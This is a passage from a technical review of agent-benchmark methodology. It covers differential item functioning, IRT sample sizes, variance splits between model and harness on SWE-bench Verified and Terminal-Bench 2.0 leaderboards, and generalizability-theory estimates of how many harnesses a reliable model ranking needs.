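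Some results look like a shift of this kind. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in four harnesses on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers. The same harness was the worst for all three models, and changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 27 points. But each model also passed one or two tasks in its worst harness that it failed in its best, which could be DIF or chance. With one attempt at each of 15 tasks, no model's difference between its best and worst harness was statistically significant by itself.

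### What researchers have tested on language models

Most of this work concerns groups other than harnesses. Personality tests were an early case. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 questionnaires written for people. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. People's answers to one of the questionnaires fall into five clusters, one for each "Big Five" personality trait, but the models' answers did not. This is a failure at the configural level, so a model's score for extraversion can't mean what a person's does. The human pattern was absent both when each question was asked in a fresh context and when all were asked in one conversation, a choice that a harness makes for an agent.

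A study of translated benchmarks comes closer to the problem of harnesses, because the same models were tested in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about a hundred models of under 20 billion parameters on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and exam questions in seven. The anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. On average across the non-English languages, 48% of the remaining mathematics problems and 32% of the remaining exam questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. The mean shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, both larger than the effect of the missing browser in the example above.

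The method would apply directly to harnesses instead of languages, but with the same limitation. Items can keep their difficulty ranks when all of them become equally harder, so anchors chosen by rank may have shifted along with the rest. Dhar and colleagues wanted to remove any such general effect because they were looking for individual items that translate badly. Someone studying harnesses would want to measure that effect, and could do so by comparing each model's results across harnesses before correcting for it.

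Other researchers have grouped models by developer. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 398 requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse to do harmful things. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal, then used a Mantel-Haenszel test, which flagged 13 requests that the two groups still refused at different rates. Only one flag remained when they scored direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text separately. Most likely, HarmBench measures several tendencies, and models with the same total differed on some of them. But Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the separate scores could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

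They also compared closed models, which users reach only through a company's service, with models whose weights are public. The closed models averaged 0.78 and the open ones 0.51, yet the DIF tests flagged no requests. A real difference in the models' tendency to refuse would produce this result, but so would a filter that a company runs around its model, if the filter made every request equally more likely to end in a refusal. A DIF test that flags nothing therefore can't show that a higher score comes from the model itself.

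Invariance can also fail between groups of items. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied 1,000 models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects, close to but measurably below the correlation of 1 expected if they were a single ability. Even so, someone who picked the top 50 models by total score for a task that needs scientific reasoning would miss about 22% of the best choices. Agent benchmarks may also combine abilities, in which case a harness could raise the score on one kind of task without improving the others.

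No published study appears to have directly tested measurement invariance across harnesses. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fits a Rasch model with separate terms for the AI model and the harness, but it gives each task the same difficulty in every harness, so it assumes there is no differential item functioning (DIF). The closest evidence is in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which estimates that success on individual tasks probably varies more with the harness than with the model. That suggests DIF is common, though it doesn't show which tasks it affects.

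### Too few test takers

Such a study would need more models than most evaluators have. Exams for people typically have many more test takers than questions, while an agent benchmark may have hundreds of tasks and a few dozen systems. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated results under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting IRT models. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable estimates of items and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. According to Bulut, who cites this work, 30 test takers are too few to recover the item parameters well.

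Suppose 30 models attempt a task in each of two harnesses, and the evaluator knows their abilities exactly. In the Rasch model, each attempt adds P(1 − P) to the information about the task's difficulty, which is at most 0.25. The variance of the estimated difficulty is therefore at least 1 / (30 × 0.25) = 0.13 in each harness. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of at least 0.52 logits and a margin of error of about one logit. The missing browser shifted the difficulty by one logit, so a DIF test would fail to detect it about half the time.

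Checking many tasks makes this harder, because a threshold that allows a false alarm on one task in 20 would produce several across a whole benchmark. With a threshold strict enough for all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, an evaluator would need roughly 150 models in each harness for an 80% chance of detecting a one-logit shift in a given task. The models should also be reasonably independent of each other, and models from the same developer are not. The 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's study represented only 50 combinations of model family and size.

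Bulut's own simulations look more encouraging. With 15 models, six harnesses and 27 to 54 of the 90 possible pairings, the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But Bulut generated the data from the same kind of model used to analyze it, and each task had the same difficulty in every harness, so runs from all the harnesses contributed to its estimate. A high correlation also shows only that the tasks are in roughly the right order, whereas detecting DIF requires measuring how much a single task's difficulty changes between two harnesses.

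Evaluators with few models can detect smaller shifts by testing several tasks together. Wallin and Huang describe SIBTEST, a method that compares groups of test-takers on a bundle of items. An evaluator who knows that one harness has no browser can list the tasks that need one before looking at any results. If there are ten such tasks and all shift by about the same amount, the standard error in the calculation above falls from 0.52 to 0.16 logits, and 30 models are enough to detect a shift of one logit.

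## What public leaderboard records say about model and harness

Public leaderboards hold task-by-task results for hundreds of systems, and several researchers have used them to estimate how much the model and the harness each contribute to performance. Their estimates differ widely. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut attributes 88% of the variation in ability to the model and 8% to the harness. *How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) finds that, on the same benchmark, picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. Much of the disagreement comes from what each analysis measures and which runs it includes.

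### Dividing ability into model, harness and pair

Bulut starts from the Rasch model, in which the log odds of passing a task equal ability minus difficulty, and splits the ability of each leaderboard run into three parts:

logit P = β₀ + μ + γ + δ − (*x*β + ε)

Here β₀ is the overall level, μ is the model's contribution in every harness, γ is the harness's contribution to every model, and δ is what remains for that particular run. The bracketed term is the task's difficulty, which consists of a part predicted from known features *x*, such as the task's repository, and a remainder ε.

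Bulut treats μ, γ, δ and ε as random draws from normal distributions, each with its own variance. The variances of μ, γ and δ add up to the variance in ability, so their shares of that total measure how much of it comes from models (μ), harnesses (γ) and particular model-harness pairs (δ).

The pair term δ includes the model-harness interaction, chance variation between reruns, and any differences the leaderboard's labels don't show, such as a newer harness version or more attempts. Most pairs appear only once in the records, which isn't enough to separate these effects. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a controlled study of medical tasks, uses a balanced crossed design with repeated runs, so its model can include a separate term for rerun variation.

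Bulut fitted the equation to 166 runs submitted to SWE-bench Verified between October 2023 and September 2026, each graded on all 500 tasks. Models account for 53% of the variance in ability, harnesses for 38% and model-harness pairs for 9%.

### What a sparse leaderboard can identify

The 38% for harnesses is hard to trust, as Bulut points out, because 93 of the 111 models in the data appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses appear with only one model.

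Suppose a model appears once, in a harness that nobody else uses, and the run scores 2 logits above average. Those 2 logits are the sum of the model's contribution and the harness's, and the two are not separately identified: however many tasks the run covers, its results can't show how much came from each.

The fitting method still produces an estimate because it assumes that the model, harness and pair effects are normally distributed. It divides the 2 logits in proportion to the estimated variances, assigning about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the harness and 0.18 to the pair. Every such isolated run gets the same 53:38:9 split, regardless of the actual effects.

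Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on what the paper calls the connected core, which is what remains after removing every run whose model appears in only one harness or whose harness appears with only one model, and repeating this until nothing changes. Suppose models P and Q both ran in harnesses X and Y, model R ran in Y and Z, and model S ran only in Z. Removing S's run leaves Z with only one model, so R's run in Z is removed next. R then appears only in Y, so that run is removed too. The four runs of P and Q in X and Y remain.

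On SWE-bench Verified the core has 35 runs, 10 models and 10 harnesses. The estimates there are quite different, but they are also imprecise:

| Part of ability | All 166 runs | Connected core | 95% bootstrap interval for the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 81% | 54–93% |
| Harness | 38% | 14% | 2–39% |
| Pair | 9% | 5% | 2–14% |

Bulut obtained the intervals by simulating 100 new datasets from the fitted model and re-estimating the shares in each. The interval for harnesses includes the 38% from the full leaderboard.

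The core also contains a different mix of models. The estimated variance between harnesses fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the variance between models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, harnesses would still account for 30% of the total in the core. So most of the drop from 38% to 14% reflects a larger estimated spread among models. Some of that increase may be model variance that was misattributed to harnesses when the data were sparse, but misattribution can't explain why the total variance also doubled. The ten models in the core probably differ in strength more than the leaderboard's models usually do.

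The split also depends on how models are labeled. Bulut treated each of the 34 runs that don't disclose their model as having its own model, and each combination of models in 23 other runs as one model. Among the 109 runs that name a single model, the split is 68% model, 24% harness and 7% pair.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better data, because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one harness and most runs attempt each task five times. From 143 runs, Bulut estimates shares of 88% for models (interval 82–93%), 8% for harnesses (4–14%) and 4% for model-harness pairs (2–6%). The core set of 98 runs gives similar shares of 91%, 5% and 4%.

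The benchmark's own team ran many models in one reference harness, Terminus-2. As a further check, Bulut estimated each model's contribution using only runs in other harnesses, and compared it with the model's ability in Terminus-2. The correlation across 25 models was 0.95. When models vary this much in strength, the leaderboard's mix of harnesses ranks them much as a single harness would.

Bulut also predicted the scores of runs left out of the fit. On Terminal-Bench, where the data included both the model and the harness, the predictions missed by 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 when using the average of the same model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, for models and harnesses that had never appeared together, the errors were 7.4 and 7.2 points, so knowing the harness didn't help. This may be as much because the sparse records measure harnesses poorly as because harnesses matter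 little.

### A harness that helps one model and not another

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a less favorable view of the leaderboard, based on an earlier set of 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions. Only 61 of them had a single usable model label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. For models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median range across harnesses was 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points across different models in the same harness.

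For comparison, the top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points, so a change of harness can evidently change a model's score by more than the gap between first and thirtieth place. But the top thirty scores are close together because they are the highest on a leaderboard that runs from 2 tasks solved to 396. The comparison therefore doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether neighboring systems in the top thirty differ. They used an exact McNemar test, which ignores the tasks that both systems pass or both fail and checks whether the rest divide more unevenly than coin flips would. None of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly. The median pair disagreed on 61 tasks, and their total scores differed by one task, while a significant difference would have required a gap of about 16. Systems further apart in the ranking were easier to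 distinguish. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, or 41 after a correction for the number of tests.

To look for interactions, Liu and colleagues took cases where two models had both run in the same two harnesses. One case involves Agentless, an open-source harness, and a harness from the software company EPAM. Bulut gives approximate values for three of the four scores, and the fourth follows from Liu and colleagues' result:

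| | Agentless | EPAM | Agentless minus EPAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 51% | 53% | about −2 points |
| GPT-4o | about 39% | 26% | about +13 points |

EPAM's harness was slightly better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and much worse for GPT-4o. The difference-in-differences test uses the interaction contrast, which subtracts one gap from the other. Here it is −2 − 13 = −15 points, or more exactly −15.1 points (−75.5 tasks).

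To judge the role of chance, Liu and colleagues drew 500 tasks at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculated the figure from all four systems' results on those tasks. They did this 100,000 times. The interaction was significant (adjusted P < 0.001), as were five of the other eight they tested.

Some of these interactions could be ceiling effects. For example, EPAM's harness beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4. A ceiling effect can't explain the Agentless case, where changing the model reverses which harness does better.

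But the resampling accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for variation between submissions. EPAM submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, solving 198, 277 and 314 tasks, and the 53% in the table is the average. With only the weakest submission, Agentless would lead by about 11 points for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so the interaction would nearly disappear. With only the strongest, it would grow to about −25 points. EPAM may have improved its harness between submissions, in which case the average combines different harnesses. Across all five pairs with repeated submissions, the median gap between the best and worst submissions was 5.4 points.

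The reversal also concerns the order of the harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats GPT-4o by about 12 points in Agentless and 27 in EPAM's harness, so the two models rank the same in both. Bulut found that the order of two models changed in only 2 of 15 comparisons across shared harnesses, both times with small gaps. Liu and colleagues conclude that no fixed correction for the harness can recover a model ranking from these submissions. That is right for models close together, but the evidence suggests that the ranking can be recovered when the gap is large.

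### How well a simple sum predicts

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) set the log odds of passing equal to the model's ability plus the harness's ability minus the task's difficulty, without the pair term. This let them combine four coding benchmarks that share few complete systems but many individual models and harnesses.

They tested the sum on systems left out of the fit whose model and harness each appeared in the data as part of other systems. They measured how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sum scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predicting from each task's average pass rate alone scored 0.852 and 0.839, and a statistical model fitted to all the data, including the held-out runs, scored 0.949 and 0.935.

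Ge and colleagues read this as evidence that model and harness contribute independently. It shows that adding the two abilities is useful for prediction, but it is a weak test of independence. In their comparison on held-out results from SWE-bench Verified, the sum scored 0.939, while taking only the larger of the two abilities, or only the smaller, scored 0.937. These formulas have very different implications. If only the smaller ability counted, for example, a better harness would not help a model whose ability was already the lower of the two. The scores barely distinguish the formulas, probably because most of the predictive power comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

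Bulut's direct test rejects a pure sum of model and harness effects on both benchmarks. In the SWE-bench core, removing the pair term worsens the fit far more than removing the harness term (χ² of 184.9 against 2.6). Pairs still account for a smaller share of the variance than harnesses, so this result doesn't make them more important. With 500 tasks per run, the test can detect even a modest departure from the sum, and some of that departure is variation between reruns. Ten harnesses are also too few to measure the harness term precisely.

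The estimates for individual harnesses deserve less confidence than the predictions. Of the 72 harnesses in Ge and colleagues' combined data, 46 appear only once, and those whose single appearance is with a strong model tend to get high ratings. Claude Code ranks 65th, and it appears on only one of the four benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other harnesses, including Terminus-2. Ge and colleagues also warn that model and harness effects may stop being independent as companies train models together with specialized harnesses.

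### The Harbor regression

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, collected new data instead of relying on submissions. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 54 benchmarks, each model once in Terminus-2 and once in its developer's native harness: Gemini CLI, Codex or Claude Code. (The Harbor-Index itself is a smaller set of 82 tasks that they selected afterwards.) They then fitted a regression to the scores of the 16 systems:

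score = baseline + model + harness + benchmark + error

The best and worst models differ by 45.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the best and worst harnesses by 8.7. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters 5.2 times as much as the harness.

That factor depends heavily on the choice of models. GPT-5-nano, a very small model, sets the bottom of the range. Without it, the same estimates give a range of 23.7 points, or 2.7 times the harness range. Among the three companies' strongest models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the range is 10.6 points, slightly more than the harness range.

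The regression has no interaction term, and each native harness ran only with its own developer's models. Moving from Terminus-2 to the native harness adds 8.7 points for OpenAI's models, 4.2 for Anthropic's and 0.5 for Google's. Codex may be a better harness than Gemini CLI, or OpenAI's models may depend more on their native harness. The data can't separate these explanations, because Shi and colleagues never ran a Google model in Codex.

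The choice of harness can greatly change the gap between leading models. In the fitted values, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 10.6 points when both run in Terminus-2, but by only 2.4 when each runs in its native harness. Reasoning settings may also explain part of the gap, since GPT-5.4 ran at its default medium effort and Claude Opus 4.6 at its default high effort.

### Why the headlines differ

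| Analysis | Data | Measure | Model | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | 166 SWE-bench Verified runs | Share of variance | 53% | 38% |
| Bulut | 35 of those runs (core) | Share of variance | 81% | 14% |
| Bulut | 143 Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs | Share of variance | 88% | 8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 average scores from SWE-bench Verified | Best minus worst | 47.9 points | 37.6 points |
| Ge and colleagues | Four coding benchmarks | Best minus worst | 8.7 logits | 4.4 logits |
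| Shi and colleagues | 16 systems on 54 benchmarks | Best minus worst | 45.1 points | 8.7 points |
| *How good is your harness?* | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gain from picking the best | Comparable | Comparable |

Variance averages squared differences, so it exaggerates the gap between a larger factor and a smaller one. In Bulut's Terminal-Bench results, the model's share of the variance is 11 times the harness's, but its standard deviation, which is on the original scale, is only about 3.3 times as large (1.55 versus 0.47 logits). For a system that passes a task half the time, a model one standard deviation better raises the pass rate to 82%, and a harness one standard deviation better raises it to 62%. That 12-point gain is well worth having, even though the harness accounts for only 8% of the variance.

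A range has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the two most extreme cases. In Ge and colleagues' results, the harness with the lowest estimate is RAG, an early baseline that retrieves files for the model to read. Leaving it out shrinks the harness range from 4.4 to 2.6 logits. Ranges also grow with the number of things compared. Liu and colleagues' figures come from ten harnesses and seven models. On average, ten random draws from a normal distribution span about 14% more than seven draws.

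Both measures depend on which models and harnesses are compared, and Shi and colleagues included only four harnesses, all general-purpose. *How good is your harness?* can therefore be right that the gains are comparable even if Bulut is right about the variance. Someone already using a leading model has little to gain from a better one, but could still gain from a better harness if theirs is mediocre.

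When few models and harnesses overlap, the split between model and harness effects depends heavily on the assumed distributions, as in Bulut's first split. An additive fit can also look deceptively good on such data. Liu and colleagues' sum of model and harness effects explains 98.9% of the variation in their core data, but it estimates 16 quantities from only 20 average scores, so a poor fit was very unlikely.

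**With or without interaction.** An additive analysis has to assign the effects of particular model-harness pairs to other terms. When Bulut drops the pair term in the SWE-bench core, the harness share rises from 14% to 19%. *How good is your harness?* also reports that some harnesses work better with some models than with others, so a particular user may not get a harness's average gain.

Leaderboards include only the results that teams choose to submit. If a company tries its harness with five models and submits only the best two, the leaderboard omits the other three, which probably makes harnesses look more uniformly helpful than they are. A score can also depend on software that nobody else has. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which uses a search procedure to design harnesses automatically, reports 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The only higher entry for that model was ForgeCode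 at 81.8%, which *Meta-Harness* could not reproduce from ForgeCode's public code.

### Why these are not causal effects

Leaderboard records can't show what a change of harness alone would do, because the teams chose the model and the harness together. A team with more money or skill may pick a stronger model, tune its prompts for longer and get earlier access to new releases. Researchers analyzing the records then attribute some of the effect of these advantages to the harness and some to the model. Newer harnesses also tend to arrive with newer models. Liu and colleagues say their estimates are not causal, and Bulut says the same.

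When two harnesses run the same model, the difference in their scores may partly reflect the limits on a run. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered the same OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points on a corrected version of the benchmark. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap. Terminus-2 apparently needed more time to reach the same result, so the size of its disadvantage depended on the benchmark's limit.

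The Harbor runs are a partial exception because Shi and colleagues assigned the harnesses themselves. OpenAI's models gain an average of 8.7 points when they move from Terminus-2 to Codex, and that gain can reasonably be attributed to the switch under those limits and settings. The factor of 5.2 can't be treated as an effect in the same way, because it compares a particular set of models with a particular set of harnesses and would change if either set were different.

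## How many harnesses a reliable model ranking needs

Someone who only wants to know which model is better needs to know whether the models would stay in the same order if the harness changed, not how much of the variance comes from harnesses. Rerunning the same test can't show that. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives an example from automated grading of language learners' replies. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the analysis also counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error, reliability was only 0.74, mainly because different models favored different replies.

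That analysis uses generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores are meant to distinguish. The analyst then identifies the facets, which are the conditions of measurement that could have been different, such as the tasks or the harness. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* defines a facet as random if the conclusion has to hold beyond the conditions tested, and fixed if it doesn't. The same data can therefore give several reliability figures, depending on these choices.

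*Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* suggests choosing which conditions to include by asking whether the person using the score would accept an observation made under other conditions as a substitute. A company that has chosen Claude Code would not accept a result from Terminus-2, but someone who claims that one model is better than another should accept it, unless the claim is only about Claude Code.

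### Counting tasks and harnesses

Hardy, Azam and colleagues apply the theory to agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They split the log odds of passing a task into separate effects for models, harnesses, tasks and each pairing of these, and estimate a variance for each. If every model attempts the same *t* tasks in the same *h* harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model-harness)/*h* + V(model-task)/*t* + V(residual)/(*h* × *t*)]

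V(model) is the variance due to differences between models that persist across tasks and harnesses, and it is the signal. The other terms are error, because they can change the order of the models. V(model-harness) is the variance due to the interaction between models and harnesses, and V(model-task) is the variance due to the interaction between models and tasks. The residual is chance variation in single attempts, which a logistic model sets at π²/3, or about 3.29. The formula omits any harness effect that is equal for all models, since it leaves their order unchanged.

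Suppose the model variance is 1, the model-harness variance is 0.5 and the model-task variance is 1. With 50 tasks in one harness, reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.02 + 0.066) = 0.63. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, such a test orders about 79% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per model | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
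|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.66 | 80% |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 | 88% |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 | 80% |

Quadrupling the tasks barely improves reliability, because the model-harness term stays at 0.5 however many tasks there are. Splitting the same 200 attempts across four harnesses cuts that term to 0.125. With 50 tasks, a reliability of 0.8 requires three harnesses and 0.9 requires seven.

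These numbers depend on how much the models differ. If an evaluator drops the weaker models and the variance among the rest is 0.25, the reliability of 50 tasks in one harness falls from 0.63 to 0.30, and reaching 0.8 takes 14 harnesses instead of three. This happens because the remaining models are harder to tell apart, not because the tasks or harnesses are worse.

The formula also applies only when all the models run in the same harnesses. If each runs only in its own company's harness, differences in the overall quality of the harnesses become error too. Suppose these differences have a variance of 0.5, and differences in which tasks each harness suits have a variance of 1. With 50 tasks, the reliability of the model ranking is then only 0.47, though the same scores rank products with a reliability of 0.95. A buyer pays partly for a good match between model and harness, so that match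 is signal in a product ranking but error in a model ranking.

### Results from nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 task attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of standardized agent runs kept at Princeton. The data cover 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. Each benchmark has two or three harnesses, typically a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark.

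| Benchmark | Models | Model-harness pairs | System reliability | Model reliability | Harnesses needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 1 |
| SciCode | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 1 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | at least 3 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | at least 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | at least 4 |
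| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | at least 7 |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | at least 9 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | at least 18 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | at least 24 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but only two, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, rank models with a reliability above 0.8. In CORE-Bench Hard, agents reproduce results from scientific papers, and SciCode is a set of scientific programming problems. Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, ranks models with a reliability of 0.148, which means that about 63% of pairs of models would be in the right order.

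The model reliabilities appear to assume a single harness. On GAIA, models account for 4.2% of the estimated variance and model-harness pairs for 7.9%. With unlimited tasks, these shares give a reliability of 0.35 for one harness, close to the reported average estimate of 0.33, and 0.52 for two. The last column of the table is therefore a rough extension of the published results to more than one harness. If one harness gives a reliability of *R*, the error variance is (1 − *R*)/*R* times the variance between models. For a reliability of 0.8, that ratio can be at most 1/4. Averaging over *n* harnesses divides the error variance by at most *n*, so at least 4(1 − *R*)/*R* harnesses are needed. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because extra harnesses don't reduce the model-task error.

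Hardy and colleagues also calculate what they call "inter-scaffold reliability". This is the expected correlation between the models' results in two randomly chosen harnesses on the same tasks:

[V(model) + V(model-task)/*t*] / [V(model) + V(model-task)/*t* + V(model-harness) + V(residual)/*t*]

Both harnesses use the same tasks, so a model that happens to suit those tasks benefits in both, and the model-task term therefore counts as agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably differ.

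A low value can occur when the models differ little, even if harnesses don't strongly favor particular models. The ranking on Online-Mind2Web is less reliable than GAIA's because the variance between models is only about 0.09. The estimated model-harness variance is about 0.3, compared with about 1.0 on GAIA.

Adding more tasks would improve reliability only a little on every benchmark. The largest possible gain is on τ-bench Airline, where unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.572 to 0.669. On Online-Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise it from 0.148 to 0.153.

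### How far to trust the estimates

Two or three harnesses are a very small sample, and on some benchmarks few models ran in more than one of them. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, has 13 models and 14 model-harness pairs, so only one model ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models did. For the other models, as for the isolated runs in Bulut's data, the results don't separate the model effect from the pair effect.

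The split between the model effect and the pair effect then depends largely on the assumptions of the analysis. Hardy and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each quantity, and updates it with the data. They give both effects the same prior, so with no data at all, the median reliability for unlimited tasks in one harness would be 0.5. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified Mini is only slightly higher, at 0.552.

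Fitting the same data in other ways confirms the problem. On USACO, a conventional linear model assigns all of the combined variance to the AI models, which implies a reliability of 1 with unlimited tasks, while a conventional logistic model assigns all of it to pairs, which implies a reliability of 0. On GAIA, where 13 AI models ran in both harnesses, the two methods give 0.34 and 0.33, and the Bayesian estimate is 0.325. The low figure for GAIA is therefore more trustworthy than those for USACO or SWE-bench Verified Mini.

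The theory also assumes that the harnesses are random draws from all those an evaluator might have used. A general-purpose harness and one designed for the benchmark probably differ more than two commercial coding agents would, which could exaggerate the model-harness variance. Online-Mind2Web also uses live websites, so if a model's runs in two harnesses took place months apart, some of that variance may come from changes to the sites rather than from how well the model and harness match.

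SciCode's high reliability may reflect only small differences in leaderboard scores, because every model solved fewer than 10% of its tasks and the analysis measures differences in log odds. An increase from 1% to 3% is a large change in log odds but only two percentage points on a leaderboard.

### Adding benchmarks instead of tasks

Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks also reduces error when the aim is to rank models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues analyzed all nine benchmarks in one statistical model, with extra terms for models that do well on a particular benchmark. For the same number of tasks, the projected reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. They also estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs.

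Adding more benchmarks can't entirely make up for using too few harnesses. In the joint analysis, the variance between models is about 0.61, and the variance from some models working better with particular harnesses, whatever the benchmark, is about 0.13. With a single harness, reliability would therefore be only about 0.82 even with unlimited benchmarks. Pooling benchmarks also changes what the ranking measures, and someone choosing a model for programming may not care how it handles airline bookings.

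Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with rankings on four outside benchmarks. Agreement averaged 0.79 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For a simple average of the nine benchmark scores, agreement was 0.46. However, the comparisons covered between six and 20 models, and the improvement was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark. The pooled results also depend heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, and removing it lowers the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

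Adding harnesses is not always the best use of money. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to five models in four harnesses on four safety benchmarks. The largest source of variance, at 59%, was that different models did well on different benchmarks. The projected reliability with eight harnesses and 12 benchmarks was still only 0.51. The study was too small to estimate the reliability of the existing test precisely, and it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88.

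### Rankings and scores

A ranking can be reliable when the scores behind it are not, because an equal shift in every score leaves the order unchanged. Absolute reliability is the reliability of the scores themselves, so its error also includes the variance in task difficulty, the variance in harness quality, and the variance from harnesses suiting particular tasks. If these variances are 4, 0.5 and 1 in the worked example, 50 tasks in one harness give an absolute reliability of 0.46 and a ranking reliability of 0.63. Four harnesses raise these to 0.73 and 0.86.

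Hardy and colleagues find that absolute reliability is lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. They conclude that the leaderboard's data can't support reliable absolute scores. Absolute reliability must be lower because its formula includes additional error, but the near-zero values may be largely due to the prior. For this analysis, they modeled passes and failures directly as 1 and 0 but kept the prior they had used for log odds. That prior puts the median standard deviation between harnesses at about 1.9, although outcomes range only from 0 to 1. Two harnesses provide too little data to correct this much.

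On GAIA, harnesses account for 47% of the variance in the Bayesian fit but only 4% in a conventional fit of the same equation. The absolute reliability with one harness is poor in both cases, at about 0.04 when calculated from the Bayesian shares and 0.22 from the conventional ones.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, appears to reach a more optimistic conclusion, that rankings hold up well when the harness changes. The study tested whether a subset of tasks can stand in for the full set, using Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven of the Princeton benchmarks. In one test, Ndzomga set aside all runs from one harness, chose tasks using the other harnesses, and then used those tasks to predict the full results of the runs set aside. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The predicted scores were less accurate,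 explaining 65% of the variance in actual scores.

This tests whether fewer tasks can rank the same systems, not whether models keep their rank when they move to another harness. The chosen tasks also count toward the full score, and this overlap accounts for some of the correlation. On Online-Mind2Web, Ndzomga's recommended method reaches a rank correlation of 0.91 for harnesses left out of the selection, while Hardy and colleagues put model reliability at 0.148. Both results can hold because a small set of tasks can reproduce a ranking of systems that gives little information about the models. Ndzomga argues that rankings are safer than scores because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order intact, but a model-harness interaction affects some systems differently from others, so it can change the order.

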